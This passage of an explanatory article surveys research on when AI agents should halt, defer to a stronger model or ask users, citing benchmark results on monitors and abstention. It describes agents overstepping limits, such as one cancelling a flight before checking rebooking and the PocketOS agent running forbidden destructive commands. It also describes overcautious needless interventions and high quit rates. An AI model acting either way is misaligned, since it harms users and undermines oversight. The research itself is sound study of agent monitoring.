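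SURE-Act raised a small agent's overall task score by up to 0.0575. In the version with the most dependable gains, the agent regains control after the controller makes the same choice three times in a row. This limits unnecessary interference but would be a poor stop rule, because the agent would continue without supervision if the controller chose to ask the user three times in a row.

### Confidence in a step and in a whole run

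Most of these signals describe one step, but the user cares about the whole run. Lin and colleagues use a two-step example to show that multiplying the steps' confidences can give the wrong confidence for the run, even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated (for example, steps with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time).

Suppose a run has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent reports 50% confidence in each. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if one coin flip decides both steps, the actual chance could be 50% or zero with the same reported confidences. It is 50% if heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, and zero if heads makes only the first succeed and tails makes only the second succeed.

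For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 50% when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1.

Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the probability that the whole run succeeds, if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, the agent gets through 50 steps about 61% of the time. This assumes that a failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that notices the failure and tries again.

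Lin and colleagues found that steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, tended to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore made longer runs look less reliable than they were. A stop rule based on that product would cause more false alarms as a run went on.

Across four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. Late overconfidence would be dangerous in a database migration, where the last step is deleting the old table.

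Whether to step in depends on the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of stepping in minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. Even a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the whole run will fail doesn't measure this. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. The probability of failure could be the same in both cases.

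### Where stepping in helps

Li and colleagues measured this difference directly in October 2026. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The agents wrote code for simulated apps in AppWorld, did household tasks in ALFWorld and shopped in a simulated store. The researchers then returned to every step of every run except the last, stepped in, and let the agent continue to the end. They did this separately with each of four interventions:

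- a prompt to reflect on the goal
- a critique from a model that had checked the work so far
- a next action written by a stronger model
- advice drawn from earlier failures

This produced about 82,000 continuations. They cover every step, so they show what would have happened even at steps where no alarm would have gone off.

The researchers also computed 14 uncertainty measures at each step from the model's token probabilities. In AppWorld, a classifier that combined them separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. The signal is moderately useful, but the classifier used measures from the completed run, when it was too late to stop the agent. It would also raise mostly false alarms if catastrophes were rare.

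The measures were much worse at showing where to intervene. For advice drawn from earlier failures, the researchers compared each measure's ranking of the steps in a failed run with how much the advice helped at each step. The best measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15. Every measure had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs, so in those runs it tended to rank steps higher when advice helped less there.

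The best measure was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own step was correct. With Gemma, this measure was among the weakest at detecting failed runs. Across all the measures, those that best detected failed runs were no better at finding the right step, and with Qwen they tended to be worse. An engineer who picks a signal by its AUC for failed runs could therefore choose one that is poor at showing when to stop.

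Finding the first error isn't enough to determine when to step in either. In failed runs that the agent could have recovered from, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, but stepping in helped most in the middle.

Intervening at a random step also lowered the average score of AppWorld runs that would otherwise have succeeded, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. The Gemma agent completed 69% of its tasks without help. If intervening in every run lowered the average score of those successful runs by 0.14, it would have to turn about 31% of the failed runs into successes to keep the overall average from falling.

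Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the benefit of stepping in from all 14 measures. They set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbed, with a target between 5% and 30%. On average, this improved results by 7.8 points across 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing. They also trained versions of the monitor on other targets, with these results for Gemma in AppWorld:

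| What the monitor learned to predict | Tasks completed when it reviewed finished runs | Tasks completed when it acted during runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Whether the run would fail | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| How much stepping in would help | 73.4% | 73.6% |

Predicting failure helped the monitor during a run but was almost useless for choosing a step to return to. Predicting the benefit worked better in both cases, but it needs training data from an environment that someone can rewind thousands of times, which is possible with a simulator but not with a live database.

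These interventions also corrected the agent and then let it carry on. A halt before a deletion would disrupt a run that was going well more than a correction would, because the agent could not finish until someone responded. It would also prevent a much larger loss in a run that was about to destroy data. The results therefore show that uncertainty is a poor guide to when advice helps, but they don't directly measure how well uncertainty would work as a signal to halt.

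### Deferring to a stronger model

An agent can hand an uncertain decision to a better model instead of halting. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small, cheap language model with a large, expensive one. The small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the uncertainty of that action exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The threshold depends on how many calls to the large model the engineer will pay for, much as Hoque and colleagues set theirs by how often a person was willing to help.

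The small model's uncertainty about its action was a better indicator of whether a step was correct than its uncertainty about its reasoning. Piatrashyn and colleagues had another model label 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. The average entropy of the action tokens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the reasoning tokens.

They tested the method on household tasks in ALFWorld and on navigation in simple grids. Handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model. These are the success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, using perplexity as the uncertainty measure:

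| Who chose the actions | Household tasks | Grid navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Large model at random steps, small model otherwise | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Large model at uncertain steps, small model otherwise | 80.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3% of the household tasks. Calling it at random steps produced about 70% of the improvement on household tasks and nearly 80% of the improvement on the grids. The rest is small enough to be due to chance. Asking for help at random also did surprisingly well in the CoinRun experiments that Plaut describes.

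Li and colleagues tried ReDAct's trigger on their own recorded runs. With Qwen on household tasks, using the trigger during the run raised the success rate from 52.5% to 69.4%. Stepping in once in every run, without any uncertainty signal, achieved 69.0%, so the benefit probably came mostly from the help and not from its timing. On AppWorld, the trigger raised the success rate by 0.4 points with Gemma and lowered it by 1.2 points with Qwen.

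Deferring to the large model also doesn't stop the agent, because the large model's action goes ahead without a further check. It would have done little to protect PocketOS, where the agent was already running on what Crane calls its developer's flagship model.

### Giving the agent permission to quit

Instead of using a numerical signal, an engineer can tell the agent when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 scenarios where another language model simulated the tools. The user means no harm but leaves out something important, such as asking the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access when it isn't clear which person that is.

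The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Merely allowing the agent to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The average covers very different responses:

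| Model | Safety without the option to quit | Safety with explicit instructions | Change in helpfulness | Runs in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | −0.01 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 | 1% |

The six proprietary models gained the most in safety, 0.64 on average, and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. Most of the open-weight models rarely quit even when told to. An instruction to quit therefore has to be tested on the model that will receive it.

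Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the time yet remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Claude's helpfulness started at only about 1 out of 3, so it could not fall much.

The scenarios were also designed to cause trouble, so quitting was often the right choice. In ordinary work, an agent that quit 72% of its tasks would be useless. The results show that a plain instruction can change behaviour a great deal, but they don't measure false alarms on safe tasks. Instructions can also fail, as they did with the PocketOS agent, whose rules, by its own later account, forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

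### Declining after the damage

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured both kinds of error by testing agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which a single change means it should refuse or ask. The change might be a missing detail in the request, a tool that fails or two records that contradict each other. In 97 of the 263 pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools.

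An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that acts at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. The measure is strict enough that a model that was right 77% of the time on each version, independently, would also score about 59%.

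Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at deciding when to refuse, so an engineer can't assume that a more capable agent will also be more cautious.

Some agents recognised the problem only after taking the irreversible step. An agent was asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. It cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported that it couldn't rebook. The traveller no longer has a flight, even though the agent's final message looks like a sensible refusal. *AgentAbstain* detects this failure by checking which tools the agent used as well as what it wrote.

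The agent should have checked for a seat before cancelling. An uncertainty signal might not have helped, because the user had asked it to cancel the flight and it had no reason to doubt how to do so. It lacked information about the next step that it could have looked up without changing anything.

About half of the pairs require only a report or an analysis, so the overall score doesn't measure the rate of irreversible mistakes. Each model also attempted each task only once.

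### Results on newer models

The newest models tested in *AgentAbstain* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 4,320 planning problems with exact solutions. In some problems, the missing information doesn't affect the answer. For example, a group choosing an apartment hasn't settled one preference, but the same apartment is best either way, so the model should choose it without asking. In the paired version of the problem, the best apartment depends on that preference, so the model should ask. Other problems have no solution unless someone relaxes a requirement, and the model should propose doing so.

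GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the problems and got both halves right in 85.6% of the pairs. Most of its errors were needless interventions, the equivalent of false alarms:

| Model | Intervened or gave an invalid answer when it should have acted | Failed to choose the right intervention when one was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 0.8% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 22% | 4% |

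This pattern is preferable before an irreversible step. But the models answered in a single turn and had no tools, so they never had to discover a problem partway through a task, which is where the flight-booking agent went wrong. A higher score here than in *AgentAbstain* therefore doesn't show that newer models have stopped acting too early. In a two-turn version, where the model had to ask and wait for a reply, many of Claude's failures came from filling in an action before the reply arrived.

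The decisions also depended on how the researchers described the required answer. On a separate set of pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both halves right 76.7% of the time with the original instructions, and 98.3% of the time on the same pairs with instructions that specified what the answer had to contain. A test of whether an agent stops at the right moments therefore has to use the exact instructions the agent will have in deployment.
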